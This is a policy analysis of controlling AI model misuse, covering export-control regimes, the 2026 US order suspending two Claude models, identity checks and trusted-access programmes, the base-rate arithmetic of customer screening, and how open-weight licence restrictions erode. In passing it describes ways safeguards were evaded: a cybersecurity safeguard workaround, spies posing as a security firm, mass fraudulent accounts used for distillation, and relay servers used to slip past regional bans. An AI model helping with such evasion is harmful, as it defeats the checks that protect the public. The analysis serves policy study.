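The case depended heavily on personal contact. Cadence had staff in China who met, wrote to and visited the customer. An API provider that opens accounts through a web page may never have spoken to the customer, so it may see fewer red flags. If AI rules copied the export standard unchanged, a company could reduce its duties by having less contact with customers.

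### Certificates, visits and smuggling

An end-use certificate is a buyer's signed statement of how and where it will use an item, often with a promise not to resell it. The certificate gives honest buyers a clear rule to follow and makes it easier to punish buyers who lie. But it is weak evidence on its own, because a front company can sign one as easily as any other buyer.

Officials visit some buyers, either before the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence or after the goods arrive. BIS carries out on the order of a thousand such checks a year worldwide. It handles tens of thousands of licence applications a year, and far more exports need no licence, so most buyers never receive a visit. If BIS cannot establish that a foreign company is genuine, it can put the company on its Unverified List. Even for items that need no licence, an exporter must then get a written statement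 from the company before selling to it.

An inspector can visit a factory to confirm that a machine it ordered is still there. But finding GLM-5's weights on the right server would not show whether there are copies elsewhere, because copying the file leaves the original in place.

Smugglers also get physical goods past export controls. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, falsifying shipping papers to hide the chips' destination. A seller that checks only its direct customer may find nothing wrong with the sale, because the deception can happen later in the supply chain.

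BIS has responded partly by asking more companies to make checks, and to check beyond their direct customers. It recommends that banks compare their customers, and where appropriate their customers' customers, with lists of companies that have shipped certain high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. Commercial services sell such lists, and a non-profit project offers them free. A bank can spot a pattern across many payments that no single exporter would see. Cloud companies might play a similar role for AI, since they can compare the behaviour of many customers who rent computers to run open models.

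The share of diversion that sellers prevent is hard to estimate, because the public cases are those in which diligence failed and investigators later found out. Successful smuggling and orders that sellers refused as suspicious seldom appear in any record. The Cadence case suggests that sellers can catch a clumsy front company if their departments share information, though a well-organised intermediary can defeat checks that rely on paperwork, as the chip case suggests.

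Gomes concludes more broadly that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative drives use into places where nobody can watch it. The smuggling case shows that evasion happens, but not that it outweighs the use that controls prevent. Gomes also cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. The survey concerns workplace bans, so it is weak evidence of how a foreign weapons laboratory would react to an export control.

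### The European catch-all

The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, also combines a list with a catch-all rule for unlisted items. Under Article 4, an exporter needs authorisation if its national authority has told it that an unlisted item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows an item is intended for such a use must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require authorisation. Member states may also require authorisation when an exporter has only grounds to suspect such a use.

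Article 5 adds a rule for unlisted cyber-surveillance products, meaning those specially designed to covertly monitor people through data from information and telecommunication systems. It applies where the buyer may use the product for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter must notify the authority if it is aware of such a purpose "according to its due diligence findings". Under the European Commission's 2024 guidelines, the mere possibility of misuse does not amount to awareness, but the exporter must take steps to assess the risk.

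The European rule thus requires an exporter of surveillance products to look for danger even if nothing seems wrong, while BIS's guidance generally requires no inquiry until there is a red flag. The European duty is workable because the seller of a surveillance system usually has few customers and knows who they are, and many of them are governments.

Article 5 would probably not cover GLM-5, because nobody designed it specially for covert surveillance. The article might cover a product that uses GLM-5 to search intercepted messages. The company exporting that product would then have the duty, and it could find out who was buying far more easily than Z.ai could.

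### Why published code escapes control

American export regulations mostly exclude published software and technology. The exclusion, in section 734.7, applies to material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting a file on an open website can be enough. Harvard Law Review links the exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The exclusion also has a practical basis, since requiring a licence to send a file to a foreign company would achieve little if that company could download it from a public site.

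Part 744 restricts American citizens and companies from supporting certain weapons programmes, whether or not the exclusion for published material applies. An American consultant could therefore break the law by helping a foreign missile programme adapt a published model, even though publishing the model was legal.

The closest precedent for open weights is the export rule for encryption software. In the 1990s the United States required licences to export strong encryption, and the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged this in court as a restriction on speech. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. In 2000 BIS began to let people post encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, if they gave the government its web address or a copy. Under the rules, posting code for anyone to download did not in itself establish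 knowledge of a forbidden export or raise a red flag.

In 2021, BIS narrowed the notice requirement to "non-standard cryptography", which it defines as proprietary or unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has adopted. The publisher emails the web address to BIS and to a coordinator at the National Security Agency, and writes again if the address changes.

This duty is coherent because the publisher knows when it posts the code and can easily send an email, and the government can compare the notices it receives with what it finds online. Nobody has to identify who downloads the code or guess what they will do with it. Z.ai could send a similar notice for each new model, and so could anyone who publishes a modified version.

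The government would learn less from a notice about a model, however, than from one about encryption code. An expert can work out what a program does by reading its source code, but nobody can yet reliably list what a model can do by reading its weights, so officials would have to run tests or ask the developer for its own test results. Encryption code also has a fairly narrow purpose, while the same model may help with medical questions, fraud and cyberattacks. And a notice would only inform the government, which could not retrieve copies that people had already made.

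The law on model weights is also less settled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections. An article in Just Security objects that controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

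### The withdrawn control on model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which briefly put the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations on the US export control list under a new classification, 4E091. The rule exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a LessWrong post with the same title as Gomes's paper, points out that the exemption left most open-source AI development outside the controls.

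Oddly, the exemption meant that a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to even a single laboratory in many foreign countries, but not to publish them for every laboratory in the world. The best defence of the exemption is that publishing brings benefits that a private sale does not, such as independent research, so a control on publication would have needed a separate justification.

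The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. It promised a replacement, but Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* described the replacement's form and timing as unclear. Traces of the old rule remain in the BIS regulations, where the definition of model weights still referred to classification 4E091 in August 2026.

One of the BIS red flags also still refers to it, and concerns companies that rent out computers to help train such a model for a customer based outside a group of favoured countries. The company should ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer that it needs one. The company can do this because it deals with the customer during training, even if it never sees how anyone uses the finished model.

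### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government next imposed restrictions by letter, which required no new entry on the list. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. The company had to cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

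Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government seems to have been worried about a way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

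In late June the department sent a letter allowing certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day.

The order was an "is informed" letter. It cited a section on military intelligence users in a few countries, including China and Russia, but it applied to foreign nationals from all countries. It did not explain which uses the models made possible for military intelligence.

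Lawyers disagree about whether using a model through an API counts as an export. American law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The Harvard Law Review argues that answering a customer's prompt releases no technology, because the customer never sees the weights or source code. BIS has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

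The government could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review responds by analogy that programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Rozenshtein considers the government's legal authority plausible and has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. That theory could support a narrower order about dangerous answers, but the June letter applied to the models as a whole.

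Harvard Law Review also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. This argument seems weaker, because the public could use the models but could not obtain the weights.

In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), four members of Congress asked the department for its evidence and criteria. They also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones that remained unrestricted, had the same capability. If an open-weight model did, the order would have removed a model whose provider could monitor it for misuse and left available one that no one could monitor centrally.

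The order failed part of the test for a coherent duty because Anthropic could not detect which users were foreign nationals and could obey only by cutting off Americans as well. The same order would have been as useless as a recall order if it had been sent to an open-weight developer after publication. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that once weights are published, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

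The government has moved towards examining models before release. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give it access to the most capable models up to 30 days early. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that officials finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers and cannot judge whether a developer has met its terms. *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, from the Atlantic Council, calls for a clear, public process that would also bind later administrations.

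### China's draft controls

China has proposed almost the reverse of the June order. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

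| | Use through an API | Sending unpublished weights abroad | Publishing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| US control of January 2025, since withdrawn | Not covered | Licence for the most capable models | Exempt |
| US order of June 2026, since withdrawn | Licence for any foreign national | Licence | Unclear |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Not covered | Licence for restricted models | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports |

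Under the draft, Z.ai would not need a licence for GLM-5 or GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public. It also would not need one to sell foreigners access through its API. A future open-weight model might need a licence if it used a technology on the final list. Officials would then have to decide on the licence while Z.ai still had the only copy of the weights.

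## Should developers check who their customers are?

When OpenAI began selling access to its language model GPT-3 in June 2020, it approved customers one at a time. Developers joined a waiting list, described what they wanted to build, and needed a second approval before offering the finished product to the public. OpenAI dropped the waiting list for supported countries in November 2021. It stopped reviewing finished products in March 2023 and credited better automated monitoring for the change.

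Those reviews looked mainly at what a product was for, much as an export official asks about end use. Providers can read every application when they have hundreds of customers, but hardly when they have millions. They now check the identity of many customers and examine the purposes of only a few.

### Identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to be verified before they could use some of its most advanced models. Singh (2025) reported that somebody had to present a government ID, and that each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. The stricter current rules in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* let each person verify only one account or organisation. A business may also have to give its legal name, address and registration number, which OpenAI can compare with official records. Verification may give a customer access to certain models and features,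 but a customer that fails keeps its existing access.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check by an outside company, Persona, which collects a photo of the ID and sometimes a selfie. Anthropic asks for this verification when a customer wants certain capabilities or as part of its safety checks. If a customer appeals, Anthropic's staff can look at the records Persona holds. OpenAI allows retries or appeals in some cases, but its staff cannot override a result manually.

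### Trusted access for security work

A security tester who has a bank's permission to break into its network asks a model much the same questions as a thief would. Trusted-access programmes deal with this by giving vetted customers a model that refuses fewer requests.

OpenAI launched its cybersecurity programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to undergo further checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, several general models refuse fewer requests for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red adds specialised models and covers authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. OpenAI generally offers Red only to approved businesses.

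An individual who wants Blue must pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. The key helps prevent someone from stealing the account after approval, a risk the identity check doesn't address. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona may check an organisation's business details before OpenAI itself assesses whether the organisation is eligible and suitable.

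Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, each requiring more evidence than the last. Individuals can apply for the first, Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must show that it registered at least a year ago, employs two certified testers, and has a recent contract, report or client reference. Specialized Access covers systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

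These documents reveal much more about a customer's purpose than a passport does. The spies who told Claude in 2025 that they worked for a security company did not have to prove it. Under this programme they would have needed a plausible firm with a history, which a state could create but many criminals could not.

Anthropic also keeps checking customers after approving them. Customers must let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, although an organisation with an exemption for Anthropic's most capable models can keep zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic caps Red Team Access at 75 users and Specialized Access at 25. If an organisation using its API console exceeds its limit, the organisation loses access in every workspace.

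The programme also gives Anthropic information it otherwise lacks about customers who use Claude through resellers. A customer that gets Claude from a cloud company must link its cloud account to an Anthropic account before applying, so Anthropic learns who the customer is. On one of Google's services, the customer must also switch on data sharing with Anthropic.

### Trusted access for biology

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected companies and institutes, including Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that researchers were warning at the time that such models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. By June, eligible organisations anywhere in the world could apply for access, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

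OpenAI has a separate programme for biologists who use its general models. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants to prove their identity and affiliation and describe research that fits their institution's mission. The contract also requires customers to name someone to watch for misuse by insiders, and to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect any. Combining the two requirements makes sense, because a duty to report suspicions would achieve little if nobody was looking for misuse.

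| Arrangement | What the customer must show | What it unlocks | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | Business records, a government ID or both | Certain models and features | Ordinary abuse monitoring |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue, for individuals | Identity, a paid plan and a physical security key | Fewer refusals for defensive security work | Monitoring; loss of access if the account's protection lapses |
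| Anthropic Red Team Access | Evidence of authorised testing work and several security controls | Help with authorised attacks | Data retention, with exemptions; a cap on users |
| OpenAI biology access | Identity, affiliation and research purpose | General models for approved biology research | The customer's own monitoring; notice within 24 hours |

### Bans by country and owner

Providers also refuse some customers because of where they are or who owns them. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on use in China and other unsupported places to organisations controlled by companies there, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. A Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company would therefore lose access. TRT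 World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported that the change could cost Anthropic hundreds of millions in revenue.

A provider can estimate a customer's location from its network address and payment details. Ownership is harder to establish, because a customer may be owned through several companies in countries with poor public registers. The rule is clear enough for honest companies to follow, but a dishonest one can hide its parent company or use someone else's account.

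### Fraudulent accounts and resellers

Reports from 2026 suggest that customers often evade these bans. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities through distillation. The accounts had exchanged more than 16 million prompts and answers with Claude, and MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) adds that one reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' unrelated requests.

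In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to *25.000 cuentas falsas para clonar Claude* (TIC's en la Web, 2026). That is an average of about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Usage may have varied widely between accounts, but at that average rate a provider might find nothing odd about a single account and still detect the campaign by comparing thousands of them.

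These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. But Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. The figures measure breaches of Anthropic's terms, not dangerous use. Distillation threatens Anthropic commercially whether or not anyone uses the resulting model to cause harm.

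In an eight-day scan of the internet, the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers, which are used to pool AI accounts and resell access to them. Its count later passed 80,000. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*, reports that more than 4,000 internet addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to one group of 304 relays. An AI provider would see only the relays, not the users behind them. Team Cymru could not read the prompts, so it could not tell how much of the traffic was distillation, other abuse or ordinary work by people in a country where the service is unavailable.

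Black-market sellers of access to American AI models operate fairly openly. In *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, Feldman, Dagher and Xiao (2026) describe a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to Claude and ChatGPT, as well as resellers who advertise online. They argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue such resellers.

People using an AI service may not know which model is answering them. In September Anthropic accused Chinese AI companies of secretly sending their customers' prompts to Claude and presenting the answers as their own, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. If the accusation is true, Anthropic received prompts from people who had never chosen to be its customers, and no check at sign-up could have identified them.

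### What vetting can establish

A good check can establish that a real person or company opened an account and takes responsibility for it. This makes it easier to ban someone permanently and gives the police a name if they need one. It also makes large-scale fraud more expensive. If each person may have only one account, someone who wants 25,000 accounts needs 25,000 identities. Anthropic responded to the February campaigns partly by tightening checks on the student, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters used most.

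The check does not identify the people who use the account. Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, told IT Brew (2025) that OpenAI's system verified organisations, not individual users. If Z.ai checked the tutoring company's registration, it would still not know who the pupils are. A relay makes this worse, because one properly verified account can serve many people the developer has not checked.

A check also cannot reveal a later change of purpose. A security firm may pass, then lose its main client and start working for criminals a few months later. OpenAI requires organisations in its cybersecurity programme to report material changes to what they said in their applications, but a firm that has turned to crime is unlikely to comply. OpenAI does not expect the programme's checks to prevent all misuse. Developers therefore need to monitor customers as well as vet them, because only monitoring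 can show that a customer's requests no longer match its stated purpose.

### Screening a million accounts

Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to people planning serious harm. Suppose also that its check performs very well, catching 95% of malicious accounts and wrongly flagging only 1% of innocent ones. It would flag 95 malicious accounts and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

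The share of correct flags depends on three numbers:

share correct = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of malicious accounts that the check flags, f is the share of innocent accounts that it flags, and p is the share of all accounts that are malicious. As with referrals to the police, p is so small that false alarms far outnumber correct flags.

Suppose the provider applies the same check only to a service that helps with cyberattacks. People planning an attack have more reason than others to apply, so 20 of the 2,000 applicants are malicious.

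| | All accounts | High-risk service |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts checked | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Malicious accounts | 100 | 20 |
| Malicious accounts found | 95 | 19 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 9,999 | About 20 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.9% | 49% |

If a reviewer spent half an hour on each flag, the first check would take nearly three years of one person's working time and the second about 20 hours. The provider would have time to phone each flagged applicant to the smaller service and ask for more documents. The other 80 malicious accounts would remain on the general service, where the provider would have to find them through monitoring, but they would not have access to the specialised help.

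The improvement in accuracy depends on malicious people applying in disproportionate numbers. If only one applicant in 10,000 were malicious, as in the general service, nearly every flag would still be wrong. But there would be only about 20 flags, so checking a small group would still limit the damage.

Real error rates are hard to find. Anthropic reports that it received about 52,000 appeals against bans of all kinds in the second half of 2025 and overturned about 1,700 bans. That is about 3% of appeals, but the share of bans that were wrong may be different, because some innocent users never appeal and a reviewer may reject a valid appeal. The 95% in the example is also optimistic, because attackers learn what a check looks for. Those who get through will probably include the best organised.

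### Proposals for wider checks

"Know your customer" rules require banks to identify their customers and watch for money laundering. Microsoft proposed in 2023 that developers of powerful AI models adopt the same principle. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) includes "appropriate identity/eligibility verification requirements" among its baseline practices for frontier models available through an API, along with content filters and limits on the rate of requests. The word "appropriate" leaves each provider to decide which customers to check and how thoroughly.

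Another proposal would make cloud companies check customers who rent large amounts of computing power. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for this in 2023 so that governments would know who could train the most advanced models. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies objected to the cost and warned that customers would move to foreign competitors. The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions.

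A rule about training would do little about the misuse of a model that already exists. GLM-5 can run on eight processors, a tiny fraction of the number needed to train a frontier model. A rule that covered rentals this small would require identity documents from many universities, start-ups and hobbyists, and the results would resemble the million-account example.

OpenAI promises safeguards for its cybersecurity programme that "rise with capability", and Anthropic's three tiers work the same way. The screening calculation supports matching checks to capability more strongly than checking everyone. A provider could ask for payment details alone for ordinary use, a verified identity for stronger models, and evidence of purpose for help with attacks or dangerous biology. Before release, it would have to judge which capabilities are dangerous, and it could get this wrong.

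### Can deployers vet their own users?

A deployer can often check its users better than the API provider can, because it knows them. Current programmes mostly avoid relying on deployers to do these checks. Daybreak Blue and Red forbid customers to share their access with outsiders, although OpenAI now lets approved partners build the models into products for their own clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

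Anthropic allows a security firm to use its model for client work if the firm gets separate approval and its own staff operate the model. Clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed, not the model's raw answers. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers write their own prompts. These limits remove most of the need to know who the end users are.

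Some deployers send their customers to the developer for vetting. Organisations can apply for Anthropic's programme in the settings of the coding tool Cursor, but Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says that they agree to Anthropic's terms. Anthropic then learns who the customer is, which might bother a deployer that worries about losing customers to its supplier.

The deployer could better protect privacy by checking its users itself and passing on only the result. Anthropic already uses a similar method to check age. A company called Yoti checks a selfie or an ID and deletes it, and Anthropic receives only a pass or a fail. The dosing firm could likewise confirm that each user works at a clinic, then send a "yes" and the user's anonymous identifier with each request.

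Requiring a firm to check its users' identities could make sense, because the firm knows when someone signs up and can carry out the check. The provider could then inspect a sample of the firm's records or try to open an account under a false name. The requirement would be excessive for a tutoring company, which has no good reason to collect pupils' passports. Anonymous identifiers alone should usually be enough for pupils.

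The method depends on the deployer's honesty. Most of the relays that Team Cymru found run software that can manage users, bill them separately and audit their prompts. Their operators may therefore be able to vet customers, but they make money by hiding them and would attach a "yes" to every request. A provider could limit the method to deployers that it has vetted itself and whose records it can inspect.

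### Privacy, exclusion and open models

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, objected to requiring government IDs and facial biometrics for access to a programming tool. Anthropic answers such concerns by promising not to train models on the data and by leaving the images with Persona. Leaving the images there reduces the number of copies, but somebody could still steal the pictures of passports and faces. Deleting them after each check, as Yoti does, would be safer, but then nobody could look at them again if a customer appealed.

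Identity checks also make it easier for governments to exclude people. If Anthropic had had every customer's passport details when the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it could have cut off only foreign customers. That would have spared American customers, but it would also have made such an order easier to issue. Where the law allows, providers can limit this risk by recording only that a customer passed the check, not their nationality.

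Small and foreign users have the most trouble passing these checks. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region and accepts IDs only from supported countries. A student who finds security flaws at home may be as skilled as a professional but have no registered business, client references or security key. Anthropic partly allows for this by letting independent researchers apply for Defense Access, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

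Verification mistakes are harder to correct when nobody can review them. OpenAI has apologised for a technical error that led it to remove some people from Daybreak Blue and ask them to verify again. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user wrote that they lost access through this error after more than a month, then failed the new check, and that support staff could not change the result. The post gives only one side, but it fits OpenAI's published rule against manual overrides. If a trusted-access programme controls who can do a job, its provider should let a person review disputed results and accept other evidence, such as public credit for discovering a flaw.

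Open weights weaken the case for vetting customers because anyone can download a model such as GLM-5.3 without an account. If an open model can do the same dangerous task as one behind an API, vetting will mostly inconvenience honest customers while attackers switch to the open model, where they are harder to catch. Where the API model is clearly more capable, vetting can delay attackers' access to the extra capability and give defenders time to use it first. A provider should review its checks whenever a comparable open model appears and drop those that only block what attackers can get elsewhere.

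## Do usage policies work where nobody can watch compliance?

A developer that never checks who its users are can still prohibit certain uses. Most large developers publish similar usage policies. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all banned illegal activities, harassment, violations of privacy and unsupervised professional advice in fields such as medicine. A developer's options after a breach depend on which legal document contains the policy.

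### Three legal forms

An API provider usually puts its policy in the service contract that customers accept when they open an account. If a customer breaks the policy, the provider can suspend or close the account. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI banned a developer who had used its model to build a bot that imitated US presidential candidate Dean Phillips and talked to voters.

An open-weight developer can instead write the restrictions into the model's licence, as behavioural clauses. One licence in the widely used OpenRAIL family forbids using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation". If Z.ai had released GLM-5 under that licence, the dosing product would breach it. Z.ai could then tell the software firm that its permission had ended, and sue if the firm carried on. But Z.ai chose the MIT licence, which forbids no particular use.

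The third form is a separate notice, which a developer publishes alongside a licence that doesn't contain the restrictions. Alibaba releases most of its Qwen models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and has a usage policy that neither the licence nor the models' pages mention. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, explain why such notices bind users weakly. People who download a model may never see the notice, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to. Apache 2.0 also gives users broad rights without limiting what they use the model for, so a user accused of breaking the notice can cite the licence in their defence.

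| Form | Whom it binds | What the developer can do alone | What it needs a court for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | The account holder | Suspend or close the account | Compensation |
| Licence with behavioural clauses | People who agreed to it, and everyone else who copies the weights if copyright protects them | Declare the permission ended | Stopping the use; compensation |
| Separate notice | Possibly nobody | Object in public | Anything more, and then only if the user had agreed to the notice |

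### Closing an account or suing a stranger

A provider can close an account without knowing the customer's real name or getting a judge's permission. The customer may return under another name, but loses access in the meantime.

An open-weight developer must do much more to enforce its usage policy. It has to learn of the breach, find out who is responsible, show that the person used its model for a forbidden purpose, and persuade a court with jurisdiction over that person to act. If the developer wins, the order binds the defendant but not other people who have copies of the model.

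When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, even though there was an obvious case to bring. Almost all image generators such as Stable Diffusion had terms that banned sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people made such images anyway. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that used altered open models to make these images, but the suit relied on California's business law rather than the developers' licences.

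When unofficial copies of Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023, the company sent takedown requests under US copyright law. It gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

API providers do not enforce everything in their policies either. Henderson and Lemley found that models would readily give medical, financial and legal advice even though their providers' terms restricted it. The providers could have trained the models to refuse, or searched their logs for such conversations. Being able to close accounts does little to enforce a rule if the provider doesn't check whether users follow it.

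### How many open models have a usage policy?

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found a usage policy for 106 of them (21.2%). Most of these policies were part of a custom licence, but Google's Gemma models, 3.4% of the sample, had a separate policy. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive licences.

The 21.2% figure excludes Qwen models because users could not learn of Qwen's policy from the models' pages or licences. These models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would raise the share to about 40%. The lower figure better indicates how many models come with a restriction that users are likely to notice.

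In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) examined 1.7 million models on the same site, regardless of popularity. Nearly 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1%, or roughly 79,000, had a licence with behavioural clauses, and about 61.5% had a conventional open-source licence. The researchers describe the use of behavioural licences as growing, but an earlier study by some of them put the share above 20%. The number of such licences may have risen while the total rose faster, or the two studies may have counted differently.

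McDuff and colleagues also ran a website where developers could build a behavioural licence from a list of 25 clauses. People used it to create 308 licences in 14 months. Every licence included ten mandatory clauses, and deception, lawbreaking and malware were among the most popular subjects. A developer can hardly detect any of these by examining a model or the code around it, because they depend on what somebody does with the output.

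McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence to usage policies "severely lacking". Software companies already use scanners that detect whether a program contains licensed code, and similar scanners could find programs that use a certain model. But they would not reveal whether a program that writes letters was writing to customers or to fraud victims. McDuff and colleagues suggest fingerprints, watermarks and public channels for reporting violations. They acknowledge that small developers in particular may struggle to find out how people use their models.

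### How restrictions get lost

A licence can only influence people who know about it. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) studied whether licence restrictions survive when programmers build applications on a model. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects that load a model from Hugging Face, and compared each project's licence with the model's. The two licences conflicted in 35.5% of the 362,424 links they found between a project and a model. Most of these conflicts involved a model with a specialised AI licence and an application with a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the applications built on models with AI licences kept a licence of that type.

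The 35.5% depends heavily on the definition of a conflict. When Jewitt and colleagues applied two existing tables of compatible licences to the same links, they found conflicts in only 1.1% and 3.2%. They reasonably prefer their own table because the older ones miss the restrictions in AI licences, but it also counts a conflict when an application's licence leaves out the model's terms. An application may contain only code that fetches the model, and its developer can release that code under the MIT licence without claiming to change the model's terms. The study therefore measured how often applications' licences omit the model's restrictions. The share of applications that break those restrictions could be much lower, or higher if the next user never learns that they exist.

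The same team repeated the exercise with different data in *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026). This time applications kept the model's AI licence in only 4.2% of cases, though that was ten times the earlier figure. StarCoder, a code-writing model, has a licence with use restrictions, and 314 of the 321 applications with a known licence dropped it. Because "a restrictive license is not enforcement", the team advises developers who need compliance to add a contract or require people to request access.

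Developers often fail to meet even the simplest licence obligations. Permissive licences require little more than passing on the licence text and the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of models with a permissive label lacked the licence text. Where a model did have the proper text and notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. Yet 74.2% of the applications had complete licence paperwork for their own code, so their developers evidently knew how licences work. Developers who do not pass on a short copyright notice seem unlikely to pass on several pages of forbidden uses.

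Restrictions also disappear as people make new models from old ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, traced more than a million links between parent models and their derivatives on Hugging Face. They started from 1,916 original models with ethical-use restrictions and checked how many of their 133,812 descendants still showed such restrictions in public. The share halved about every 1.31 steps. In symbols:

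share still showing a restriction ≈ 0.5^(n / 1.31)

Here n is the number of steps from the original model. The formula gives about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three.

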